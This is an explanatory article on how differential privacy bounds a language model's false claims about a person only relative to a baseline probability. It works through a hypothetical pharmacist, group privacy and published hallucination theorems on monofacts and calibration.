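# Why differential privacy does not protect people from being fabricated about

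## What differential privacy and fabrication are

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical standard for learning from personal data while limiting what the result reveals about any one person in it. The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith defined it in 2006. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) lists Apple, Google, Meta, LinkedIn and the US government among its users. Some developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, also use it, because these models sometimes reproduce private passages from their training text. A developer who trains a model under DP can prove a limit on how much any single record in the training data changed the model.

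Fabrication is a separate problem. A *fabricated claim* is a false statement about a real person that the model generates itself. For example, a chatbot asked about a little-known person may mention a conviction, an illness or a dismissal that never happened and that appears nowhere in the training data.

### How a language model produces text

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next *token*, meaning a word, part of a word or single character. Training fits these probabilities to the way tokens occur together in a very large collection of text, as Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) explain in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*

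The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. The training program runs a batch of passages through the formula and computes a *loss* for each one, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. For each passage, it then computes the *gradient*, the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the loss fastest. It averages these gradients, moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction, and repeats the process many thousands of times. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

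After training, the parameters stay fixed. To answer a question, the system gives the model the question, draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. No step in this loop looks up a fact. Suppose a small-town pharmacist is named Maren Oskeld. If the text so far is "In 2019 Maren Oskeld was", the model returns probabilities for the next token whether its training data contained forty pages about her or none, and the system draws one.

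### The guarantee

*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) introduces its definition of DP with an old survey technique. A researcher wants to know how many people have done something illegal. Each respondent flips a coin in private. On tails, the respondent answers truthfully. On heads, the respondent flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. A guilty person then says "yes" with probability 3/4 and an innocent one with probability 1/4, so a "yes" from any one person proves little. The researcher can still estimate the overall share of guilty people by doubling the fraction of "yes" answers and subtracting one half.

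The general definition replaces "guilty or innocent" with two *neighbouring datasets*, which are identical except for one record. By the usual convention one dataset contains the record and the other lacks it; some authors instead swap the record for a different one. Call the two datasets D and D′, and let M be any procedure that involves chance, such as a full training run that ends in a finished model. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

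Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The inequality means that adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny added amount δ. It also holds with D and D′ swapped, so one record can't make an outcome much less likely either.

The pair (ε, δ) is the *privacy budget*, and smaller numbers mean a stricter guarantee. At ε = 0.1 the probabilities may differ by about 11 per cent, at ε = 1 by a factor of 2.7, and at ε = 10 by a factor of about 22,000. The coin-flipping survey has a ratio of 3/4 to 1/4, or 3, so its ε is about 1.1. If both ε and δ were zero, the outcome could not depend on the data at all, and nobody would learn anything from it. The δ is a margin for failure, and it has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. Dwork and Roth call values near that fraction very dangerous, because a procedure that published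 a few people's complete records could then meet the guarantee.

The guarantee holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power and any amount of outside information. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) applies it even to an attacker who has the model's parameters and controls the rest of the training data. But the guarantee only compares the probability of an output when a record is included with its probability when the record is left out. It does not limit either probability on its own.

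What differential privacy protects depends on what counts as one record, the *unit of privacy*. The choice is easy in a medical database, where each patient has a row, but text has no such obvious division. Brown and colleagues list units that researchers have tried, including single words, sentences, documents and everything one user wrote. Google's VaultGemma, a language model trained under DP from the start, uses sequences of 1,024 tokens. If Maren posted on a patients' forum for ten years, her posts might fill dozens of such sequences, and the stated budget applies to each sequence separately.

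Taking everything Maren wrote as the unit would protect her better, but would still leave out what others wrote about her. Brown and colleagues give the example of Alice, who texts two friends about her divorce. Even if all of Alice's messages were deleted, her friends' messages to each other would still discuss the divorce. A unit that covered everything about one person would close this gap, but someone would first have to find every passage about that person, including those that never name them. DP became attractive partly because its users don't have to make that kind of judgement about content.

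### Training under differential privacy

Abadi and colleagues' method, DP-SGD, limits each record's influence at every training step. A developer could in principle instead train a model in the ordinary way and add random noise to the finished parameters. Abadi and colleagues rejected this because nobody can say precisely how the final parameters depend on one record, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model.

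1. The program picks a random group of records. Each of the N records in the dataset has the same chance q of entering, so the group holds about L = qN records.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record in the group. Ordinary training needs only the average, and *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, identifies this as the slowest part of the method.
3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient's length exceeds a fixed limit C, the program shrinks it to length C and keeps its direction; shorter gradients pass unchanged. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size.
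4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divides by L.
5. It moves the parameters against this noisy average and charges the step to the privacy budget.

Clipping has to come before averaging. Many developers clip the averaged gradient for stability, but this lets one unusual record dominate the group. In DP-SGD, no record can change the sum by more than C, and because the noise grows in proportion to C, it can hide a change of that size. None of these steps examines a record's content, so true and false sentences go through the same clipping and noise.

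Each training step uses the data again, so the privacy loss adds up. A procedure called the *privacy accountant* keeps the running total. The simplest rule adds together the ε of every step, which soon gives a total too large to be useful. Abadi and colleagues devised a tighter method that tracks the whole distribution of the privacy loss. In their example, each of 10,000 steps uses a group of 1 per cent of the data, with noise of σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The best earlier theorem gave ε ≈ 9.34, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of more than 11,000. The new method gave ε ≈ 1.26, a factor of about 3.5, for the same training run.

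The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the noise added for differential privacy often makes a model perform significantly worse, and that results depend heavily on the clipping limit, noise level and batch size.

### From the model to what it writes

So far the guarantee covers only the model's parameters, but Maren cares about the sentences the model produces. A property called *post-processing* extends the guarantee to those sentences, because anything computed from the output of a DP procedure, without going back to the private data, satisfies DP with the same budget. To prove this, let f be the later processing, here the drawing of an answer from the finished model, and suppose first that f involves no chance. Take any set S of answers, and let T be the set of all models from which f produces an answer in S. The answer falls in S exactly when training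 produces a model in T, so the DP inequality for T also gives the inequality for S. *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) extends the proof to an f that involves chance by treating it as a random choice among fixed rules.

The bound therefore applies to every answer from a DP-trained model. Suppose ε = 1 and a model trained without Maren's one record would write a certain sentence about her once in 1,000 answers. With her record in the data, the rate is at most about 2.7 in 1,000, plus δ. The probability is over both the noise during training and the random sampling of tokens. The guarantee holds only if the system doesn't return to the data, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that opens Maren's file when somebody asks about her.

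*Group privacy* is the guarantee that applies when a person, such as Maren, has several records. Removing one record can change the probability by a factor of up to e^ε, so removing k records can change it by a factor of up to e^(kε). At ε = 1, that is a factor of 20 for three records and 148 for five. The sentence above starts at a probability of one in 1,000, so with seven records the limit passes 100 per cent and no longer excludes anything. The δ term also grows with k, and Vadhan shows that the bound excludes nothing for any outcome once k exceeds ln(1/δ)/ε, which is about 23 records for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

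These are upper limits, and the true influence of a person's records is often far below them. The weakening is also deliberate, because a model must be able to learn what many records have in common. Dwork and Roth point out that replacing a whole survey population of cancer patients with healthy teenagers ought to change the answers. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma* that a model with their sequence-level guarantee has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in one sequence, but can in general supply a fact that many sequences contain.

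### Three ways a model can harm the same person

Suppose Maren has epilepsy and once described it in a forum post under her own name. If a model trained on the forum reveals her condition to a stranger, that is a *leak*, because the statement is true and comes from the training data. Brown and colleagues describe an attack on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, that recovered a person's full name, address and phone number. Fioretto and colleagues recount how the South Korean company Scatter Lab trained a chatbot on users' KakaoTalk messages, and the chatbot reproduced private conversations even though the company had tried to remove identifying details. DP training directly addresses this danger, at least when the secret appears in only one or a few records.

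Suppose that a gossip page once falsely accused Maren of stealing morphine from the pharmacy, and that the model repeats the accusation. This is a *repeated falsehood*, an untrue statement that comes from the training data. DP applies to it exactly as it does to the secret. If the accusation appears in a single record, the bound applies in full. If thirty sites copied it, k is 30, and the e^(kε) factor leaves little or no protection.

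In the last case, nobody has ever written anything bad about Maren. A user asks who she is, and the model answers that a court convicted her in 2019 of forging prescriptions. The model was trained on many news reports about pharmacists and courts, and sampling likely tokens one after another can produce a fluent sentence that attaches such a story to her name. The claim is fabricated even if the details are true of some other pharmacist, because no text in the training data said them of Maren. The clipping and noise can hide the influence of a record in the data, but the data contains no record of her being convicted.

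The stranger who reads the answer cannot tell whether the model fabricated a false claim about Maren or repeated one from its training data, and both may do Maren the same damage. Only a search of the training data can distinguish them. The discussion below covers fabricated claims.

### What "private" seems to promise

Dwork and Roth open their book with a promise to the data subject, who "will not be affected, adversely or otherwise", by allowing the use of their data. The promise covers only the effects of allowing that use, a limit people tend to miss, so a "private" model may still make statements about Maren. Brown and colleagues observe that people have at times read the guarantee as a promise that their secrets are safe, but it cannot protect secrets that others also write about.

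The way sellers and developers describe DP leaves room for the mistake. In its March 2025 guidelines on DP claims, NIST, the US standards agency, gave the hypothetical example of a vendor guaranteeing that nobody could ever re-identify a person in the database. Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2026) warn in *We Need a Standard* that organisations often fail to disclose the details of their guarantees, which can lead readers to misjudge how strong they are. Google DeepMind's product page for *VaultGemma* advertises models that are "private by design", though the stated aim is the narrower one of preventing the memorization and leaking of training examples. The trade publication ITdaily went further with its headline, *LLM that Stays Silent when Necessary*, which describes an ability that DP training does not provide. These examples don't show how many people hold the mistaken belief, but they are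 a plausible source of it.

Sinha and McKenna write that when a fact occurs in a single sequence, the model's *response* will be statistically similar to that of a model that never trained on the sequence. But a model that never trained on any text about Maren still produces a response when asked about her. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh and Pruthi (2026) found that models trained under DP tend to make more false statements than models trained without it, and that the problem worsens as the privacy budget gets stricter.

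## What the privacy guarantee does and does not limit

In *Differential Privacy* (2006), Dwork warned that a damaging disclosure about a person can still happen. The guarantee is only that the presence of the person's data will not cause it. Dwork added that nothing the person did or failed to do could have prevented the disclosure.

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the chance that a model will generate the false claim that Maren Oskeld, an imaginary pharmacist, forged prescriptions. If that chance is already high without her record, it will still be high when her record is included.

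### Why the promise is relative

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not learn without it. Dwork and Naor (2010) proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that, under some technical conditions, no useful database can meet this absolute standard.

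In their example, the exact height of the American radio host Terry Gross is a secret, and a database reveals the average heights of women of different nationalities. Somebody who has heard that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can look up the average and subtract two inches. Without the database, the remark reveals fairly little. The method works even if Gross's own height was never in the database, so she could not have protected herself by refusing to take part.

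The proof turns this story into a general method. A database is useful only if people can learn answers from it that they could not have guessed beforehand. Somebody who holds the data can process a string of such answers into a shorter string, r, that looks random to everyone else. They use r as a one-time key to encrypt the secret, and release the result as a hint. The hint is useless on its own, but anyone with access to the database can learn the answers, recompute r and decrypt the secret. Adding noise to the answers does not prevent this, because a technique related to error correction recovers the same r from approximate answers.

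Dwork and Naor concede that their hint-giver is arguably contrived, and they do not think researchers should stop trying to limit disclosure. They argue that usefulness itself makes an absolute guarantee impossible.

The theorem is about true secrets, but a small change to the example produces a falsehood. Somebody who wrongly believes that Gross is two inches *taller* than the average Lithuanian woman will infer the wrong height from an accurate database. A chatbot can make a similar mistake when it combines general patterns from its training text with an error in the user's question, even if neither comes from a record about the person.

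### Harm to people who never took part

DP replaces Dalenius's standard with a comparison between two situations, one with the person's record in the data and one without it. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, gives the example of a smoker named Mary, whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. The finding harmed her, but her participation did not, because her premiums would have risen whether or not she took part. The finding may also help her if it leads her to join a programme to quit smoking. DP aims to ensure that Mary suffers only the harms that follow from the study's conclusions. Dwork and Roth use the same example and hold that the study did not leak the smoker's information.

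*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the person could not have taken part in the study. The first Cancer Prevention Study, which established the link between smoking and cancer, followed its volunteers until 1972. An insurer can use its results to infer that a chain smoker born in 1985 has a much higher risk of lung cancer, and the smoker may well resent this. But the study cannot have used the smoker's data, because the smoker was not yet born. Kifer and colleagues conclude that an unwanted inference is a privacy breach only if including the person's own information caused it.

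By that definition, a model that fabricates a conviction for Maren has not breached her privacy, because no record of hers led to the claim. The insurer's inference about the smoker rests on good evidence, while the claim about Maren is false. DP treats the two cases alike because its definition compares the probabilities of outputs and ignores whether they are true.

### A limit on cause and effect

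Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2019) formalize this idea in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*. They show that DP is equivalent to a limit on how much changing one data point, while leaving the others alone, can change the probability of an output. They measure this causal effect with the relative risk used in medical trials, which is the probability of an outcome under one treatment divided by its probability under another. If the treatment is including Maren's record, the ratio for any output is at most e^ε, ignoring δ.

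Differential privacy (DP) does not guarantee that the output reveals almost nothing about a person, though people often want this from a privacy guarantee. Tschantz and colleagues illustrate the difference with a mother and son, Ada and Byron, who consider joining a DP survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes influence Byron's, so his answer also reveals something about her. If Ada changed only her answer, the probability of any result could change by a factor of at most e^ε. If her genes had been different, Byron's answer might have been different too, and the limit would be e^(2ε). The e^ε limit therefore applies to the data point Ada provides, but not to the fact it records. The computer scientist Frank McSherry, whom Tschantz and colleagues cite, describes this as the difference between protecting "secrets from you" and protecting "secrets about you".

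A language model's training data contains many sources like Byron. News stories about pharmacists, posts about Maren's town and articles about her relatives all have some statistical connection to her, and they remain in the data when her own record is removed.

Kifer and colleagues illustrate the imaginary world that DP uses for comparison with Jessie, a 52-year-old who answers a census. In that world, the Census Bureau replaces her response with a fixed one, chosen in advance, before it computes anything. Her actual response cannot influence the output there, so anything people infer about her from that output rests on general patterns, such as the make-up of her community. They consider such inferences legitimate statistics.

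In the alternate world for a language model, the developer trains the model without Maren's record, and a user asks about her anyway. The *baseline probability* of a claim about her is the chance that the model makes it in that world.

### The limit for a false claim

Let c be a false claim about Maren, b its baseline probability, and p the probability that the model makes the claim when her record is in the training data. The limit on p needs only two published results. The definition of DP covers every set of possible outcomes, and the post-processing theorem extends it from the finished model to the model's answers. The rest is a deduction from those results. Fix a question, such as "Who is Maren Oskeld?", and let S be the set of all answers that contain c. Substituting this S into the definition gives

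p ≤ e^ε · b + δ

At ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4. If the baseline is one in a million, the claim can appear in at most 7.4 answers per million, plus δ. If the baseline is 0.3, the formula gives 2.2, which excludes nothing because no probability exceeds 1. At this ε, the formula sets no limit when the baseline is about 0.135 or higher.

The definition also covers the opposite outcome, in which the answer does not contain c, and this gives a somewhat better limit for high baselines. With a baseline of 0.3, the model avoids the claim with probability 0.7 when Maren's record is absent. Including the record can divide that 0.7 by at most 7.4, which leaves about 0.095. The claim therefore appears with probability at most 0.905. In general,

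p ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − b − δ)

A ceiling of about 91 per cent is little comfort to Maren.

A baseline of one in a million applies to one claim in one answer, so the overall risk can be much higher. The set S could contain every answer with any damaging falsehood about Maren. If there are 1,000 such falsehoods, each with a baseline of one in 10,000, and no answer contains more than one of them, the baseline for the whole set is 10 per cent. Repeated questions also raise the risk. If a finished model has a one in 1,000 chance of making a claim in each answer, independently each time, and 1,000 users each get one answer, the chance that at least one of them reads the claim is about 63 per cent.

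p and b are also averages over the random noise in training, whereas a developer usually releases a single model. A p of one in 1,000 could mean that every possible model makes the claim occasionally, or that one training run in 1,000 produces a model that always makes it. This matters less when p is very small. If p is at most 7.4 in a million, training has at most a 0.074 per cent chance of producing a model that makes the claim in 1 per cent or more of its answers.

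### A model that ignores its data

With the smallest possible privacy budget, ε = 0 and δ = 0, no record can influence the output. Tschantz and colleagues equate ε = 0 with *noninterference*, a computer security term for the complete absence of an effect. Dwork and Naor observe that a procedure that always outputs an empty string, or a purely random one, clearly preserves privacy.

A program that answers every question about every person with "A court convicted them of fraud in 2019" has the same perfect privacy (ε = 0). Its output does not depend on its training data, so adding or removing Maren's record changes nothing, and the baseline probability of the false claim is 1. If the program instead made the accusation at random 30 per cent of the time, the baseline would be 0.3 and ε would still be 0. A program that always answers "I don't know" also has ε = 0, and it never makes a false claim.

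Even a useful model that learns from its data, the kind a developer would release, can make the same false claim about Maren. A developer could take any good model trained under DP and add a rule that responds to her name with the story of the 2019 conviction. The rule does not depend on the training data, so by post-processing the combined system keeps the same (ε, δ). It remains as useful as before on every other subject, but it makes the false claim whenever somebody asks about Maren.

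This example shows that, for any ε and δ, a system can satisfy DP and still always make the false claim. A formula that uses only ε and δ therefore cannot put a ceiling below 100 per cent on the chance of a false claim. Any lower ceiling has to include the baseline probability. Real models don't contain a rule about Maren, so the example does not show how often they fabricate. How often they do depends on what they learned from everyone else's records and on how their developers trained them to respond when they have little information.

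### What one correcting document can do

Because the inequality holds in both directions, DP also limits how much a record can *reduce* the chance of a false claim. Dwork makes the point in general terms: whether a person joins a dataset should barely affect an adversary's ability to inflict "harm (or good, for that matter)". For Maren, the good could be an accurate profile in a local newspaper which mentions that she has never faced a criminal charge. Swapping the two datasets in the definition and rearranging gives

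p ≥ e^(−ε) · (b − δ)

At ε = 2, the profile can lower a baseline of 0.3 to about 0.04 at best. At a much stricter ε = 0.1, the profile can lower it only to about 0.27. A stricter privacy budget therefore reduces how much a single correcting document can help. The actual reduction at ε = 2 could be far smaller than the limit allows.

For high baselines, the opposite outcome again gives a tighter limit, p ≥ 1 − e^ε · (1 − b) − δ. The table combines the four limits and ignores δ. Each cell gives the lowest and highest probability the claim can have after one record about Maren, true or false, is added to the training data.

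| Baseline probability | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.9 to 1.1 in a million | 0.4 to 2.7 in a million | 0.14 to 7.4 in a million |
| 1% | 0.9% to 1.1% | 0.4% to 2.7% | 0.14% to 7.4% |
| 30% | 27% to 33% | 11% to 74% | 4% to 91% |
| 90% | 89% to 91% | 73% to 96% | 26% to 99% |

Knowing ε alone is not enough to narrow these ranges. For example, a procedure that only checks whether Maren's record is present could make the claim with probability 0.3 if the record is absent and 0.04061 if it is present. This procedure satisfies DP at ε = 2, so the definition alone does not rule out a drop this large.

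Several correcting documents can lower the rate further than one can. With k of them, e^(−ε) becomes e^(−kε), so ten accurate documents at ε = 0.1 could bring a baseline of 0.3 down to about 0.11. Maren needs at least 58 documents at ε = 0.1, six at ε = 1 or three at ε = 2 before DP permits that rate to fall below one in 1,000. The δ term hardly affects these numbers. Vadhan (2017), in *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy*, gives a version of the group bound in which the extra term is e^(kε) · δ / (e^ε − 1). In the rearranged lower limit, this term subtracts at most δ / (e^ε − 1), which is about one in a billion for ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, however many documents Maren collects.

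If δ = 0, no number of documents can reduce the probability of the false claim to zero. Dwork notes that an output with probability zero on one database must then have probability zero on every database, because any database can be turned into any other by changing one row at a time. So if the training procedure could produce the false claim on some dataset, however strange, it could also produce it on a dataset full of corrections, though the probability could be too small to matter. DP training of language models normally has a δ above zero, which weakens the result slightly.

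Withdrawing from the data has the same limited effect. If Maren persuades the developer to delete her only record and retrain, the chance of the false claim can fall by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from δ. Dwork presents this as a virtue because people have little to gain by concealing or misrepresenting their data, so someone joining a medical survey can answer honestly without much risk. But DP's deliberate limit on each person's influence also means that someone can do little to stop a model from making a false claim by changing or withdrawing her data.

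None of these limits applies to a correction that a chatbot opens while it answers a question.

### Names, towns, jobs and the question itself

The baseline probability depends on everything the model learned from other people's records. A name can suggest a person's sex, age group or country, and a job can suggest which kinds of story might involve them. If many news reports in the training data describe pharmacists who forged prescriptions, a model can learn that association without Maren's records, and DP permits this by design.

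Text about relatives and namesakes also contributes to the baseline. If Maren's brother was convicted of fraud, the reports about him are not Maren's records under any of the usual units of privacy, unless they also mention her. If another woman named Maren Oskeld forged prescriptions in a different country, the articles about her remain in the training data when the developer removes everything about the pharmacist. Brown and colleagues make the related point that private facts can concern people who never contributed data, and they mention the "shadow profiles" that Facebook created of people without accounts.

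A user can further raise the probability of a false claim by putting details into the question. The inequality holds separately for every possible question, with the same question on both sides, so any increase caused by the wording becomes part of the baseline.

Suppose a model trained without Maren's record makes the forgery claim in one of 10,000 answers to "Who is Maren Oskeld?" and in 30 per cent of answers to "What happened to Maren Oskeld, the pharmacist in our town, after the prescription scandal?" If her record is included in training with ε = 2, differential privacy limits these rates to 7.4 in 10,000 and about 91 per cent respectively. The privacy budget is the same for both questions, but the person asking the second question supplied the job, the town and the suggestion of a scandal, none of which had to come from the training data.

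The source of the user's details makes no difference. Even if somebody copied Maren's job and town from a stolen personnel file, the theft occurred outside the training procedure, and DP is a property of that procedure alone. This limitation comes with one of DP's main strengths, which is that the guarantee holds whatever the attacker already knows, because it compares two models that face the same attacker with the same knowledge.

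Brown and colleagues write that, for text, DP protects privacy "to the extent that withholding one user's data from the dataset can". Withholding Maren's data does not stop the model from associating pharmacists with forged prescriptions, or a user from mentioning that she is a pharmacist. Little-known people are especially exposed because the training data contains little specific text about them to outweigh such associations.

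### Rumours and planted lies

DP can limit the repetition of falsehoods in the training data. Suppose the baseline for the forgery claim is one in a million, and one forum post in the training data makes the accusation. A model trained without DP might memorise the post and repeat it often. With DP at ε = 2 and the post as one record, the probability that the model makes the claim is at most 7.4 in a million, plus δ.

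The guarantee holds regardless of who wrote the post or why, so it covers an honest mistake, a malicious rumour, and a lie that somebody planted in the hope that a model would learn it. The developer does not have to know that the post is false, which is an advantage over any method that relies on checking facts. However, the guarantee covers only falsehoods that the model repeats from its training data, and only those that are rare in that data.

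Under group privacy, this protection weakens with every copy of the lie, and at ε = 2 seven posts are enough to push the limit above 100 per cent. A single long article can also count as several records if the unit of privacy is a sequence of tokens. An attacker who understands the unit of privacy can therefore defeat the guarantee by posting the lie several times in slightly different words. The attack might still fail, because a limit above 100 per cent means only that DP no longer rules out its success.

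The guarantee also covers only the data used in DP training. A developer may take a model trained on web text without DP and then use DP to train it further on a company's private documents. A rumour from the web text is then part of the baseline. Leaving out one of the company's documents does not remove the rumour, so the privacy budget stated for those documents does not cover it.

### Treating the whole person as one record

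A stronger unit of privacy would cover every copy of an accusation. If a developer could gather every passage about Maren, including what others wrote, and treat it all as one record, the limit would be e^ε · b + δ for all the posts together.

But the baseline would now be the probability that the model makes the claim after training without any text about Maren. A larger unit removes more text from the comparison and does not lower this probability. If other people's records and the wording of the question give the claim a baseline of 30 per cent, the guarantee at ε = 2 still allows a probability of up to about 91 per cent.

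Treating everything about a person as one record also strengthens the limit on corrections. If each document is its own record, 58 accurate documents at ε = 0.1 may together reduce a baseline probability of 0.3 to less than one in 1,000. If everything about Maren is one record, the same 58 documents count once and cannot reduce it below about 0.27.

The same limit applies to true facts. Suppose a model with no information about Maren would name her correct occupation in 1 per cent of its answers by luck. With the whole person as the unit of privacy and ε = 2, training on every article ever written about her can raise that rate to at most about 7.4 per cent, plus δ. At least 92 per cent of answers must then either name a wrong occupation or give none. DP does not determine the split. Most answers will be false if the model guesses when it lacks information, but harmless if it says "I don't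 know".

A developer can choose a larger ε for this larger unit, which lets the model learn more from both true facts and copied lies. No setting of the inequality lets the model learn from accurate records about Maren but not from inaccurate ones.

### The reply that DP never promised accuracy

Defenders of DP can accept all of this. Tschantz and colleagues report that supporters of the original view have repeatedly said that DP was never meant to prevent every harmful inference, and that preventing all of them is impossible. Dwork and Naor's theorem supports this position. Dwork and Roth are equally open about accuracy, stating in their opening chapter that a smaller ε gives better privacy but less accurate responses.

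The defence is mathematically sound. A false claim with a baseline probability of 0.3 does not violate differential privacy, just as a rise in a smoker's premiums does not, so the result is not a flaw in the theorem. The mistake is to infer from "this model is private" that "this model will not harm me by what it says about me", which nothing in the definition supports.

The harder disagreement is over which comparison should define a privacy violation. Kifer and colleagues describe an older approach in statistics, which compares what people could infer about somebody after a data release with what they knew before it. They reject this approach because it would count the discovery that smoking causes cancer as a violation of every smoker's privacy. Differential privacy compares what people can infer about somebody from a release that used that person's data with what they could have inferred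 from one that did not. Some researchers are unhappy with that choice and have proposed definitions they intend to be stronger.

Kifer and colleagues' argument is good for statistics about cancer but less convincing for fabrication. Suppose an employer who has never heard of Maren asks a chatbot about her and reads a fabricated claim that she was convicted of forging prescriptions. The older comparison, between the employer's opinion of her before and after reading the answer, shows a drastic change. Under DP's comparison, the use of her data did her almost no harm, because the employer would probably have read much the same thing from a model trained without her record.

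## Why language models invent facts about little-known people

Differential privacy (DP) keeps the probability of a false claim near its baseline, so a false claim stays likely if the baseline is high. Theorems published since 2024 explain why language models so often make things up about little-known people, even when every sentence in the training data is true.

Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved the first of these theorems in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. *Hallucination* is the field's usual word for a plausible falsehood that a model generates, whether or not it concerns a person. One of their examples is a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word should assign some probability to such sentences, because people write them all the time. But if a model generates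 one from scratch, it will almost always be false, since very few of the possible combinations of person, food, place and day ever happened. *Pretraining*, the first stage of training, rewards a model only for predicting text well, and the developer then uses the same model to generate text.

The theorem concerns *arbitrary* facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. The inequality 572 < 120,523 is *systematic* because a model can learn the rule behind it, and Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for models to get such facts wrong.

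### Birthdays that appear once and birthdays that never appear

Suppose the training data contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 600 are about people, such as Einstein, whose birthdays appear at least three times. Another 200 are about 100 people whose birthdays appear twice each. The last 200 are about 200 people whose birthdays appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. Many other people's birthdays do not appear at all.

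The probability that the next birthday statement published gives a birthday absent from the data is called the *missing mass*. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate it, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If we remove one of the 1,000 statements at random, the other 999 lack its birthday only if that birthday appeared exactly once, which is true of 200 statements. So a new statement should give an unseen birthday about 20 per cent of the time. Kalai and Vempala call the share of statements whose fact appears exactly once the *monofact rate*.

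Suppose 200 people account for all the missing birthdays, and the model has learned their names from other text. To match the way people write, the model should make 20 per cent of its birthday statements about them. But it has no information about their birthdays, so it spreads that 20 per cent evenly over 200 × 365 = 73,000 combinations of name and date. Only 200 of these combinations are true, so about 19.9 per cent of all the birthday statements it generates are false.

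This model predicts correctly in the sense that it is *calibrated*, which means that its probabilities agree with true frequencies. If a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast. For a language model, Kalai and Vempala group the statements to which the model gives the same probability, and compare that probability with the group's average frequency in real text. Here the model gives each of the 73,000 combinations a probability of 0.2/73,000. The average frequency is the same, because the 200 true combinations make up 20 per cent of real birthday statements and the others never occur. *Miscalibration* is the amount of probability that would have to move between statements to make every group match.

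### The monofact bound

The proof follows the same steps as the example. Turing's estimate shows that the missing mass is close to the monofact rate. Calibration forces the model to give unseen statements about as much probability as they have in real text. Nearly all unseen statements are false, and the model cannot tell which ones are true, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. With probability at least 99 per cent over the choice of training data,

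hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 · (true statements ÷ false statements) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The last term is tiny for the data sets that developers now use. The third term is also tiny for facts like Alexa's lunch, which have an enormous number of false versions. For birthdays it is 300/364, or about 0.82, which is more than the monofact rate in the example, so this version of the theorem guarantees nothing about them. A later version fixes this.

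Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound can't be much higher in general. They describe an algorithm that memorises every fact in its training data, including those that appear only once, and spreads the remaining probability over unseen statements. This algorithm is nearly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is at most the monofact rate.

Little-known people are the main source of monofacts, which are facts that appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala mention public meeting notes, which may record unremarkable facts found in no other document. Developers also remove duplicates from their training data, which turns some repeated facts into monofacts. Adding data may not reduce the share of monofacts, because in many collections with a long tail of rare items, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows.

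Monofacts do not explain every hallucination. Models often invent academic references, although real papers usually appear in several places. Kalai and Vempala suggest the cause may be limited capacity, since a model has to store a vast number of facts in its parameters.

### Telling valid statements from invalid ones

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date in each of three attempts, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls. The researchers also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, which is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2001).

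| Model | University and year in its answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Carnegie Mellon, 2002 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Harvard, 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | MIT, 2007 |

Each model also gave a different wrong title for Kalai's thesis, and none of them searched the web. This is an anecdote about one man, from a test in May 2025. But Kalai is a published researcher whose thesis is on record, so most people are probably harder cases.

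The same paper explains such errors by comparing generation with a simpler task. Imagine a test that mixes valid statements and random errors in equal parts, and a classifier that has to label each one "valid" or "error". Any language model can serve as the classifier. It labels a statement valid if its probability of generating that statement is above a threshold, which is one divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

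generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − (valid statements ÷ errors) − miscalibration

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake. It can label a false statement valid, which happens when the model's probability of generating that statement is above the threshold. The threshold is at least twice the statement's share of the test, so the model's rate of generation errors is at least twice the rate of these mistakes on the test. The classifier can also label a valid statement an error, which means the model has given true statements too little probability. If the model is calibrated, it must have given the missing probability to other low-probability statements, most of which are false.

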